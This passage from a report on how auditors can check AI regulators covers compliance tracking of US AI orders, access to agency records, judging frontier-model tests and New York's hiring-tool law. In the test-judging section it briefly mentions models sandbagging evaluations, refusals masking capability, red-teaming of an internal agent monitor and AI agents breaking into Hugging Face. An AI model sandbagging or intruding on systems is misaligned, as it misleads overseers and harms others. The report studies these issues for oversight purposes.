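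Lawrence and colleagues found published plans from 5 of the 41 agencies they thought were probably covered. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce and Homeland Security were among the agencies without a published plan. The total of 41 was the researchers' own estimate. The White House had not published a list, and a member of the committee responsible for deciding which agencies were covered did not answer their question.

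The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) could ask agencies directly whether they had met their AI requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies and found that 10 had implemented all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had implemented some, and one was exempt. GAO made 35 recommendations, most of which were still open in mid-2025.

GAO found that, of the six agencies that said they had powers to regulate AI, only the Departments of Justice and of Health and Human Services had written the plan for M-21-06. Of the other four, Interior cited a lack of resources, Homeland Security had set up a working group with no end date, and Transportation's plan was still under review by other agencies. Agriculture said that its AI work was mostly internal research, which doesn't really explain the missing plan, since the memorandum was about AI outside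 government.

Sixteen more agencies, including Labor, the Treasury and the Environmental Protection Agency, said they had no regulatory authority over AI, and GAO recorded them as outside the requirement. Some of these answers are doubtful. The Labor Department, for instance, enforces workplace safety law, which would presumably apply to a machine controlled by an AI system. An agency could take itself out of the audit by saying it had no authority, without ever doing the review of its powers that the order required.

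Some agencies did not know whether the order covered them, and one told GAO it was "likely" covered. The White House science office told GAO it had designated 14 of the 23 as "implementing agencies", but it had never informed them. It thought agencies with a seat on the relevant committee should have known.

GAO recommended that the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) send out a list of the agencies the order covered, and OSTP refused. It argued that the order required it to decide which agencies were covered but not to tell them, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*. On a strictly literal reading OSTP had a point, because the order contains no "shall notify" clause. GAO still graded the requirement as only partly implemented, citing the federal government's general standards for internal control, under which agencies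 should communicate decisions like this one. A line-by-line tracker built only from the order's text would have missed the lack of notice, which probably explains some of the missing plans.

The uncertainty about coverage also changes the result. Of the 41 agencies on the researchers' list, 88 percent had no plan. The researchers had checked 12 of the 14 agencies that the science office later named, and 9 of those 12 (75 percent) had no plan. Among the six agencies that acknowledged to GAO in 2023 that they had regulatory powers, the figure was 67 percent. Compliance was poor on any of these counts, but an agency head who wanted to dispute the finding would first question which agencies were counted.

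The same thing happened with another duty, to publish an inventory of the agency's own uses of AI. Of 220 agencies, 76 percent had no inventory. Many may have had no AI to list, so Lawrence and colleagues also looked at just the 49 where an earlier study had found AI in use. Of these, 47 percent had no inventory. The second figure is more reliable because those agencies had AI uses to report.

### One order, two verdicts

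In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Stanford researchers counted 150 requirements in it, more than three times as many as in the three earlier measures combined. GAO and Stanford both tracked the order, and their results seem contradictory at first.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements that the auditors selected. The auditors chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the management of AI or the hiring of AI specialists across government, and had clear deliverables. They then compared agencies' documents with the text of the requirements and interviewed officials. They rated a requirement as fully implemented if the agency's evidence satisfied all of it, and as partly implemented if the evidence satisfied some of it.

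Some of the 13 requirements were easy to meet. Two required an agency only to "consider" something, though the personnel office went further on one of them and authorised a faster way of hiring. GAO's grades did not account for lateness. The General Services Administration was supposed to issue a framework for clearing AI products for government use by January 2024. It finished in late June, and GAO still gave it the highest grade.

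Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) used public sources to track all 150 requirements. To confirm that a requirement was complete, it looked for evidence beyond White House fact sheets, such as an agency's announcement, a published report or press coverage. After 90 days, the White House listed all 21 requirements then due as complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11, rated 8 as in progress and could not verify 2. At 180 days, the White House reported that agencies had completed all 69 requirements due by then. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed 49, found 11 in progress and could not verify 9.

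These results don't show that the White House was wrong about the nine. In February 2024 Stanford HAI had found only the fact sheet to support a claim that the Transportation Department had set up a new AI working group. The group may well have existed, and an auditor with legal access could have asked for its minutes. Secrecy was reasonable in other cases. Homeland Security did not publish details of agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and even a list of agencies that had not finished could have helped an attacker.

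So the two groups differed in what they could see and in what they chose to look at. The effect of the rule for unverified items is easy to calculate. Suppose a requirement in progress always counts as not done. Unverified ones could then count as not done, be left out of the calculation, or count as done.

| | Requirements | Verified | Unverified | Score if unverified = not done | Score if unverified = left out | Score if unverified = done |
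|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier measures, November 2022 | 45 | 12 | 26 | 27% | 63% | 84% |
| 2023 order, due by day 90 | 21 | 11 | 2 | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| 2023 order, due by day 180 | 69 | 49 | 9 | 71% | 82% | 84% |

The evidence on the earlier measures supports any score from 27 to 84 percent, depending on how unverified items are counted. If they count as done, the 2022 result is as good as the 180-day result for the 2023 order, although the researchers had confirmed a far larger share of the later requirements. The wide range also shows how little they knew in 2022.

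The compliance rate also depends on how the checker counts work in progress. Stanford's announcement at 90 days led with 19 of 21 requirements, or 90 percent, by counting those in progress along with those that agencies had finished. Finished requirements alone made up 52 percent.

The choice of items has an even larger effect. At 180 days, Stanford could confirm 71 percent of the requirements that were due but only 54 of all 150, or 36 percent. Both figures are correct, but the first is fairer for judging whether agencies were on time. GAO found that agencies had met all 13 of the requirements it checked, but those were less than a tenth of the order, and the result is not evidence about the rest. Choosing items with firm deadlines doesn't always make agencies look better. In the 2022 data, agencies had verifiably met 27 percent of all the requirements and also 27 percent of those with deadlines.

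Even the number of requirements depends on judgement. GAO described the 2023 order as having more than 100. The Stanford team counted a passage of the 2019 order with five objectives as one requirement, and graded it unknown. Counting the objectives separately would lower their score for the three measures from 27 to 24 percent, without any change in what agencies had done.

For frontier models, the most important part of the 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department. GAO didn't check this requirement because its review covered only management and hiring. Stanford rated it as in progress based on public statements and press reports, since the department had disclosed nothing about what companies sent it. Neither check showed whether the department was doing this job properly. An auditor of the government's work on frontier models would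 have to include this requirement, even though it is hard to grade, and get the department's records.

### The Pentagon's plan

The most recent audit of this kind, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), reviews the Pentagon's progress on its 2022 plan for what it calls Responsible AI. The plan has 64 lines of effort, with an office responsible for each. The Pentagon does not regulate AI companies, but its central AI office acts rather like a regulator within the department, writing guidance and overseeing how the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

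As of April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out, 29 of the 64 efforts (45 percent) remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. A working council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter that said who should do what or how often it should meet. Officials from four parts of the department said they had run into difficulties in that period that more collaboration might have eased.

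The count of unfinished efforts shows that the department is behind. The staffing and council findings are more useful because they help explain why, and they supported specific recommendations for a charter and action on staffing. The department agreed to both, and GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. An auditor who tracked a frontier-model regulator line by line would similarly want to know how many technical staff it had hired, even if the law set no number.

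GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets on the battlefield. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six principles of Responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of several hundred is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memorandum, which Alissa Czyz, GAO's director for the review, distinguished from a formal department instruction. An auditor can report that a project departs from them, but should not call this a breach of a binding rule.

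### Boxes ticked without effect

The survey of projects matters because a department could finish all 64 efforts and still deploy systems that nobody monitors. Line-by-line tracking is useful for checking whether a document exists, but much less useful for checking whether the document changed anything.

The plans for regulating AI are the clearest example. The Energy Department published its plan on the required template, with "None" written in every section. Health and Human Services used the same template to list 11 statutes that might let it regulate AI, more than 30 collections of information and four planned regulatory actions. The 2022 study counted both departments among the five that complied, and GAO later marked both as having fully implemented the requirement. "None" may be the right answer for Energy, which told GAO that it had no authority to regulate AI, but the form doesn't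 show whether anyone at the department looked for anything to report before filling it in.

The inventories of AI uses have similar problems. GAO marked 20 of 23 agencies as having prepared one, and the other three said that they had no AI uses. GAO's auditors found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories. The State Department had listed 15 uses that it later decided were not AI. Lawrence and colleagues found that the Homeland Security inventory omitted the facial recognition system that the border agency uses to check travellers, though the agency had a public website about it. GAO warned readers that a tick in its table showed only that an inventory existed, but people tend to overlook such warnings.

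The 2023 order seems to have produced much better compliance on paper. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of large agencies had submitted either the compliance plan that the budget office required or a written statement about their AI use, compared with 12 percent for the earlier regulatory plans. The comparison exaggerates the improvement a little, since the 12 percent came from a list that included many small independent regulators. Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 25 said they were writing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 mentioned setting up safeguards, and 9 explained how the safeguards worked. Of the chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named, 89 percent already held another senior job, which could mean either that the post is nominal or that a well-placed official has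 taken it on.

Publishing a score can encourage empty compliance. After Lawrence and colleagues released their first findings in December 2022, several agencies posted inventories. The researchers welcomed this but warned that if agencies start working towards the tracked measure, it stops being a reliable sign of whether they are prepared.

A partial remedy is to give each important row two tests: whether the agency produced the required thing, and whether it served its purpose. For a regulatory plan, an auditor could pick a product that the agency clearly regulates and that increasingly contains AI, such as cars for the Transportation Department, and see whether the plan deals with it. For the EU's AI Office, a record of compliance dialogues with every provider would pass the first test, but the second would need evidence that a provider changed something afterwards. The second test takes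 far more work than checking a website, so an auditor can apply it only to a sample of rows. It is probably better to choose rows by how much harm a failure could cause than by how easy they are to grade.

### When the directive disappears

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 order. It had been in force for less than 15 months, and some of its deadlines, which ran as long as 540 days, had not yet passed. The latest Stanford assessment had come out three days earlier.

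GAO began another audit of AI requirements in November 2024 and finished it in September 2025, so the revocation came partway through. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 current requirements from laws, orders and guidance but does not grade agencies on any of them. It is unclear whether the auditors originally planned to give grades. They also got less help than before, as the White House budget and science offices both declined to meet them, although the science office sent written comments.

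An auditor still has duties to check after an order is revoked, because the duties in a directive often rest on several legal texts. Congress had required the inventories of AI uses by statute in 2022, so that duty survived. The budget office replaced its 2024 guidance on agencies' use of AI in April 2025, but the new memorandum still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. GAO still drew on M-21-06 for its list more than four years after most agencies had missed that memorandum's deadline. An auditor who records the legal source of every duty from the start can drop the duties that have lapsed and keep checking the rest.

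The rows also need dates. If a requirement lapsed in January 2025, an auditor can still say whether the agency met it while it applied, and should give it a separate grade such as "lapsed" if it ended before its deadline. A tracker that keeps only the current status would wrongly show a revoked duty as a failure, or drop it and hide a real failure. Even a completed row can go out of date. The 2020 order required the budget office to publish a roadmap of its planned AI guidance. GAO marked this as implemented because the October 2023 order contained such a roadmap, but the president later revoked that order and the roadmap with it.

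A government can also keep the name of a policy and change what it means. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy that put speed first. In it, Responsible AI meant using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Three months later, GAO still counted the department's incomplete efforts against the 2022 plan. That was reasonable, since the plan's 64 efforts were the only detailed list available, but the count doesn't show how many of the 29 unfinished efforts the department's leaders still wanted to finish. An auditor in that position should ask the leadership to state in writing which efforts it has dropped, and report those separately from the ones it still intends to finish.

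## Getting the regulator's records and understanding them

Many of a regulator's duties, such as reviewing developers' incident reports, leave evidence only in its own files, so an auditor has to get those files and understand them. Audit laws usually give auditors the right to see the files, but differ in what an auditor can do if the regulator refuses.

### From a request to a lawsuit

In the United States, every federal agency must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information he or she requires about the agency's duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances. The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, also sets out the steps that follow a refusal. Most audits don't need those steps, because the auditors ask for documents and settle any difficulties with the agency's staff.

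If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can send the agency's head a formal letter stating the legal authority and reason for the inspection. The head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and why. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the agency's head and Congress, and can sue 20 days later in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish disobedience as contempt. A lawsuit can therefore start no sooner than about 40 days after the formal letter.

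The executive can block the lawsuit in some cases. GAO cannot sue over records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute specifically exempts. The President or the budget director can also certify that a record falls under the freedom of information exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. They cannot delegate this decision and must explain it fully to Congress. If the US ever has a federal regulator for frontier models, its case files against developers would probably count as law enforcement records. A president could then keep the most useful files out of court, but would have to take public responsibility for it.

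GAO tested the procedure in court when it sought records of the energy policy group chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney. According to GAO, Cheney's representatives argued only that GAO lacked authority and would not discuss a compromise. GAO formally demanded the records in July 2001 and sued in February 2002. In December 2002 a judge dismissed the case, ruling that the Comptroller General had suffered no injury that entitled him to sue, and GAO did not appeal. Congress responded in 2017 by writing into the statute that GAO may sue for records and that courts must recognise this authority. No court seems to have ruled on the new wording, and because the right to sue rests partly on the Constitution, Congress may not have settled the matter.

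State auditors may get records more easily. California law gives the State Auditor access to state agencies' records, including confidential ones, and makes it a misdemeanour for an official to refuse. The auditor could therefore read the incident reports that California's frontier-model law exempts from public records requests.

### The DOGE audit

In September 2026 GAO finished an audit in which none of six agencies gave it everything it needed. The audit was about data security, not AI, but two of the six, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), are regulators.

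The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a Trump administration programme that placed teams in federal agencies to cut costs and modernise software. The January 2025 order that created it told agency heads to give its central office full and prompt access to their unclassified records and systems. Members of Congress asked GAO whether the teams had protected the data they could access. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that, after 18 months, GAO could not determine the extent of the teams' access at any of the six agencies.

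Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) argued that GAO could not conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party (FedScoop, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, 2026). The SEC believed that only a committee or its chair could request one, according to *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), a summary of GAO's report on the satirical blog Bureaucracy Times.

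The agencies' argument has some basis in the statute, which requires GAO to carry out an evaluation when a committee requests it and does not mention ranking members. But the same passage also lets the Comptroller General start evaluations without a request, and agencies must hand over information regardless of who asked for the audit. GAO replied that it had ample authority. If the agencies' reading prevailed, the minority party in Congress could not get an audit of a regulator unless GAO chose to start one.

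The table shows how much GAO could establish at each agency.

| Agency | What GAO could establish | What it could not | Reason the agency gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | various levels of access to eight systems; six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | whether the others had finished the training | undue burden; litigation or the nature of the information |
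| Education Department | two of the six team members had access to its systems; five of the six had signed the IT rules | the level of access; whether the sixth had signed | litigation or the nature of the information |
| SEC | one background check was under way and another dated from 2017 | whether the 2017 check had a favourable result | no authority; litigation or the nature of the information |
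| NOAA | its team had access to some systems | whether it had applied security controls | no authority |
| Small Business Administration | almost nothing | which systems the team could use | none |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | officials said that DOGE liaisons had standard access | which systems, and what that access allowed | none |

The first four agencies in the table reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, some of them containing personal information. GAO could not tell whether team members could alter that information or only view it. The CFPB and the SEC told GAO that they had found no security or privacy incidents involving the teams. GAO could not verify this because neither agency gave it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. GAO reached no conclusion on whether anyone had misused data.

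GAO rejected the agencies' reasons. It said that pending litigation does not limit its right to information, that it must keep records to the same standard of confidentiality as the agency's head, and that it had routinely obtained the same kind of material for other cybersecurity audits. The CFPB's lawyers called the review a "fishing expedition". The objection about burden has some merit, since an audit does take up an agency's time, but it doesn't explain why the bureau couldn't produce training records for its whole team.

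Withholding records may even have helped the agencies that did it. The Treasury's payments bureau gave the auditors access, and GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) criticised its security controls, reported that a DOGE team member there had failed to secure information properly, and made six recommendations. The agencies that withheld records got a report that their conduct was impossible to assess, which was embarrassing, but less so than a proven failure would have been. An auditor can reduce this advantage by testing whether an agency kept and produced the records its own rules require, because a missing record then counts as a failure.

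Auditors can use ordinary records to check whether someone entered an agency's systems. In its audit of the National Labor Relations Board, GAO compared the DOGE team's access request forms and the board's approvals with sign-in logs, and interviewed staff. It found no evidence that, between mid-April and late July 2025, the team entered the human resources systems it had asked to use. GAO left out the earlier period because the board's inspector general was investigating it. According to beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), Wired reported in July 2026 that a government report found no access to sensitive systems but also described the deletion of records that would have shown such access. Auditors should ask an agency to preserve its logs on the first day, before deciding which ones to read.

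Auditors can also work around a refusal. When the CFPB declined to meet with GAO about its downsizing, citing litigation, GAO relied largely on court filings and other public documents. Mondaq's *GAO Issues Initial Report Addressing CFPB Reorganization And Downsizing Efforts* reports that GAO found the bureau had dropped 17 of the 34 enforcement actions under way at the end of January 2025. GAO could do this because lawsuits create public records. The EU AI Office's talks with developers are private, so an auditor without access to its files would have very little to go on.

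### How European auditors got into the bank files

The European Court of Auditors had a similar dispute with the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. In 2016 the auditors could complete only part of their review of that supervision because the ECB withheld many documents, according to Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight*. The ECB argued that the auditors didn't need the documents. In 2017 another EU body, which winds up failing banks, removed all ECB data from the evidence it gave the auditors, according to the law firm Orrick. The European Commission took the auditors' side.

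The EU treaties oblige institutions to give the auditors any document they need, but set no timetable like GAO's. The auditors can go to the Court of Justice to protect their own powers, but in January 2019 they instead asked the European Parliament and the Council to support them and, if necessary, to change the law (Public Finance Focus' *EU auditors demand access to European Central Bank documents* (2019)).

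The European Court of Auditors and the ECB reached an agreement that August (ECB, 2019). The auditors could see whatever they needed, but would read sensitive information about individual banks in a controlled environment on the ECB's premises. Their later audit, *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023), examined the supervision of ten banks with high levels of bad loans. They concluded that the ECB did not systematically use its powers against banks with poor processes for identifying such loans, which nobody could have established from public documents.

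The settlement came almost three years after the 2016 report. Auditors of the AI Office should start from a stronger position, because the ECB could rely on treaty provisions that protect its independence and limit what auditors may examine, whereas the Commission, which contains the AI Office, has no such protection.

### Secrets in the files

A frontier-model regulator's files may contain classified test results, developers' trade secrets and information that could help an attacker. These are all better reasons to refuse auditors access than most of the agencies in the DOGE audit had.

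Audit bodies usually deal with classified records by using auditors with security clearances, as GAO already does. A clearance would not be enough, however, if an intelligence agency tested the models. The President could designate the US government's classified benchmarking of frontier models as foreign intelligence, which would prevent an auditor from suing for the records. A legislature that wants such a programme audited should include a right of access in the law that sets it up.

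Trade secrets are easier to handle because the regulator already holds them and an auditor is bound by the same obligations. In Britain, the *National Audit Act 1983* entitles the head of the National Audit Office to the documents he or she reasonably requires. HMRC, the tax authority, asks staff in its guidance to let auditors read taxpayers' information on its premises where possible, and notes that the auditors have a statutory duty of confidentiality. An AI regulator could adopt the same arrangement. Developers might still object in the United States, where GAO's confidentiality duty does not allow it to withhold information from Congress.

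GAO also has little power to bypass the regulator and get records directly from the company. It can subpoena a private party only for records it already has a right to access by law or agreement. Unless a frontier-model statute or a contract granted that access, GAO could not demand a developer's test results to compare them with the regulator's records.

Some audit findings are too security-sensitive to publish in full. If a regulator had cleared a model despite a known way around its safeguards, for example, a full public account would teach others the method. Auditors commonly write a restricted report for the legislature and the regulator and a shorter one for the public, but the regulator may use secrecy as an excuse to remove criticism. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for outside evaluators working inside AI companies that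 would suit auditors too. The company gets a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluators keep editorial control and disclose whether any redaction is material to their conclusions.

An auditor can check some things without seeing secret material such as the test questions. Suppose the Model Safety Office, the invented regulator from the first section, kept a log of every test, recording the date, the test's name and version, the laboratory, the official who signed it off, and whether the result was above or below the danger threshold. Each entry would also include a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change but reveals nothing about them. From this log, an auditor could check whether the Office tested each model before clearing it and whether the model it cleared was the one it had tested.

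Such a log should also cover the instructions and filters around a model, because a developer can change those without changing the files that the hash covers. The Office could alter or delete entries, which is a reason to send the auditor a copy of each one as it is made. A log also can't prove that a test took place as described. For that, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper on checking compliance with treaties, suggests either secure hardware or inspectors who watch the tests. The paper acknowledges that inspectors need enough access to be sure that the researchers are testing the right model, and that this access is itself a security risk.

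### Judging whether a test was sound

An auditor can have every file and still be unable to tell whether the regulator did its job. Suppose a file shows that a model passed a test because it correctly answered 12 of 100 questions about making a pathogen, below the danger threshold of 20 percent. The file also shows that the test took place on time and that an official signed the result.

A generalist auditor would probably have approved the file, but someone who knows how these tests work would ask what happened with the other 88 questions. If the model got 40 wrong and refused to answer 48, it was right on 12 of the 52 it attempted, or 23 percent. That does not prove that the model is dangerous, since the questions it refused may have been harder. But the 12 percent score partly measures how often the model refuses, and a user who found a way past the refusals might get many more correct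 answers.

The refusals are visible in the raw results, but other flaws may not be. The testers may have given the model too few attempts or no access to tools, or the model may have sandbagged, which means deliberately performing worse than it could. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors would want proof that testers had drawn out a model's full abilities, but warns that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. In those cases, an auditor could reasonably ask only whether the regulator had looked for such flaws with the best methods available at the time.

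A regulator can make the auditor's job easier by recording more than the test score. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) covers the testers' expertise and experience, the software they put around the model, the method, and how the test relates to the way people will use the system. If the Office's file had included these, even a non-specialist would have known which questions to ask an expert, though they would still have needed the expert to answer them.

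Specialists with good access find things that documents do not reveal. In March 2026, an evaluator from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. But skill doesn't make up for limited access. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An auditor of a regulator would have even less time with the model, and usually none.

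Scholars disagree about how far existing audit bodies could fill this role. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a hypothetical government project to build AI with general human-level abilities, argues that GAO and the inspectors general are unlikely to have the deep technical expertise to test the project's risk management. It suggests modelling closer monitoring of a single programme on special inspectors general, such as those for Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2008 bank bailout. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more optimistic. He proposes that GAO and the inspectors general audit agencies' own use of AI, but says they would need investment in technical capacity. Both positions imply hiring people with expertise in AI and auditing, who are rare.

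GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI systems in government. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. But those algorithms were far simpler than a frontier model, and checking how an agency manages its software is very different from judging a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge. GAO does not seem to publish how many of its staff could judge such a test.

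No single recruit could cover the whole job. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the skills AI auditors need, which range from statistics and software engineering to corporate governance and law. An audit office would probably do best with a small permanent technical team that knows what to ask, and outside specialists on contract for particular tests. The office would need to vet the specialists and require a cooling-off period before they could work for a developer.

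Independent specialists are hard to find. Caputo notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has some of the necessary skills, but it also tests frontier models for the government, so GAO could not rely on the center to judge its own tests. Most other experts work for the developers or hope to work for them.

AI could help with the volume of material. Caputo suggests that GAO and other congressional support agencies build tools that let staff question an agency's records in plain language. Such a tool could, for example, search thousands of a regulator's test files for high refusal rates, and staff could then examine the files it flagged. The audit office would still have to check a sample of the files the tool had passed over and be careful about whose model it used. If it used an OpenAI model to read the regulator's files on OpenAI, a regulated company's model would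 be helping to judge that company's regulator.

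## Repeating the regulator's own enforcement checks

An auditor can test whether a regulator's conclusions were right by repeating its checks on the same cases and comparing the results. This is called re-performance. The clearest published example involving AI is a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller on how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line and checked whether officials had followed their own procedures.

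Local Law 144 governs employers rather than frontier models, and much of the software it covers only scores or ranks job applicants. But a frontier-model regulator could easily end up like the city department that enforces it, with staff who are new to the subject and who rely mostly on evidence that companies choose to publish.

### The hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless the tool has had an independent "bias audit" within the past year. The auditor works out how often the tool advances people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women gives women a ratio of 0.8.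 The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city 10 business days before using the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The department has enforced the law since July 2023 and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer keep using a tool that scores 0.5 if the employer posts the result, although other laws prohibit discrimination. The Comptroller could therefore fault the department only for failing to notice when an employer's bias audit was missing, inadequate or badly published, or when candidates got no notice, and not for tolerating a biased tool.

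### Thirty-two companies, checked twice

The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

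One company can account for several of the 17 potential violations, for instance by posting an incomplete summary of a bias audit whose author worked for the software vendor. Dividing 17 by the 32 companies therefore doesn't give the share that broke the law. If the total was exactly 17, anywhere from 1 to 17 companies were involved, or 3 to 53 percent. Nobody has fully investigated the 17, so some may turn out to be lawful. The comparison with the department is still fairly sound, since even if half of them were lawful, the department would have found one problem where there were eight or nine.

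An auditor who repeats a check should apply the same legal standard to the same evidence, preferably without knowing what the regulator decided. The auditor then compares the results case by case and looks into each disagreement. A disagreement can arise because the regulator overlooked a fact, because the evidence has changed since the regulator looked at it, or because the two saw the same facts but read the law differently. In the last case, the auditor may be wrong.

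Changes to the evidence make it harder to repeat checks under this law. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 bias audits, contained in 44 reports, between July 2023 and November 2024. They noticed that employers and bias auditors were overwriting old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. They had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had properly saved it. The department doesn't seem to keep a public collection, so an auditor who repeats a 2024 review in 2025 may read a different document from the one the officials read. A regulator can prevent this by saving a dated copy of everything it reviews. That would be just as useful for frontier developers' safety frameworks, which companies also revise.

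A second review can also give a rough estimate of how many breaches both reviewers missed. Suppose a regulator finds 6 breaches in a set of files, an auditor finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The auditor caught 5 of the regulator's 6, which suggests that the auditor catches about five-sixths of all breaches. If so, there are about 18 breaches in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about two remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers tend to miss breaches that are hard to spot. The method is no use in New York, because the department's list has only one entry.

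### Calling the complaint line

The department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches. Its then commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number of complaints about Local Law 144 (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). That could mean there were few breaches or that complaints weren't reaching the department.

The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general line for questions and complaints, with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's records did not list most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

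The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret without the number of calls, which neither DLA Piper nor Timko and Schmidt give. If three out of four calls failed, the true share of lost complaints could plausibly be anything from 19 to 99 percent, but if 30 out of 40 failed, the range would narrow to between 59 and 87 percent. Whatever the rate, the call in which an operator sent someone back to the accused employer shows a fault in the system.

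If three-quarters of callers fail to reach the department, it hears from about one in four. Even four times as many complaints would still be very few, so lost calls can't fully explain the low number. The rest is probably because applicants seldom know a tool has screened them. In its guide, the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and details of any notice they received. An applicant whose employer broke the law by sending no notice is unlikely to know any of this. Test calls cannot detect this problem, because the auditor's caller already has a complaint prepared.

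This kind of test costs little and suits almost any regulator that takes reports from the public. The auditor writes a script, preferably about an invented company so that nobody investigates a real one, then tracks each report to the regulator's case system. California's frontier-model law requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report serious incidents, and an auditor could send in test reports. The office doesn't have to read them, but if a report never arrived, the office couldn't decide whether to read it.

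### The unused workbook

The department's staff had a formal Enforcement Workbook for investigations, and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical advice. They had good reason to use both, as Mayuga had told the Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination. The Comptroller found that staff had neither used the workbook nor consulted the technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The failure presumably extended beyond the 32 companies, DLA Piper notes. (The technology office is not a model of compliance itself, having only "partially implemented" the Comptroller's three 2023 recommendations on the city's own use of AI, according to Smart Cities Dive.)

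According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the department did not consistently use the technology office to decide whether a tool fell under the law. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. An official can't tell from a website which duties apply, and has to ask how recruiters use the score and perhaps watch them do it.

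The Comptroller also found gaps that the department could have avoided without special expertise. Complaint records lacked information about the complaints and their outcomes. The department also did not routinely track the dates of companies' bias audits. An employer can rely on an audit for only a year, and a spreadsheet could flag the expired ones.

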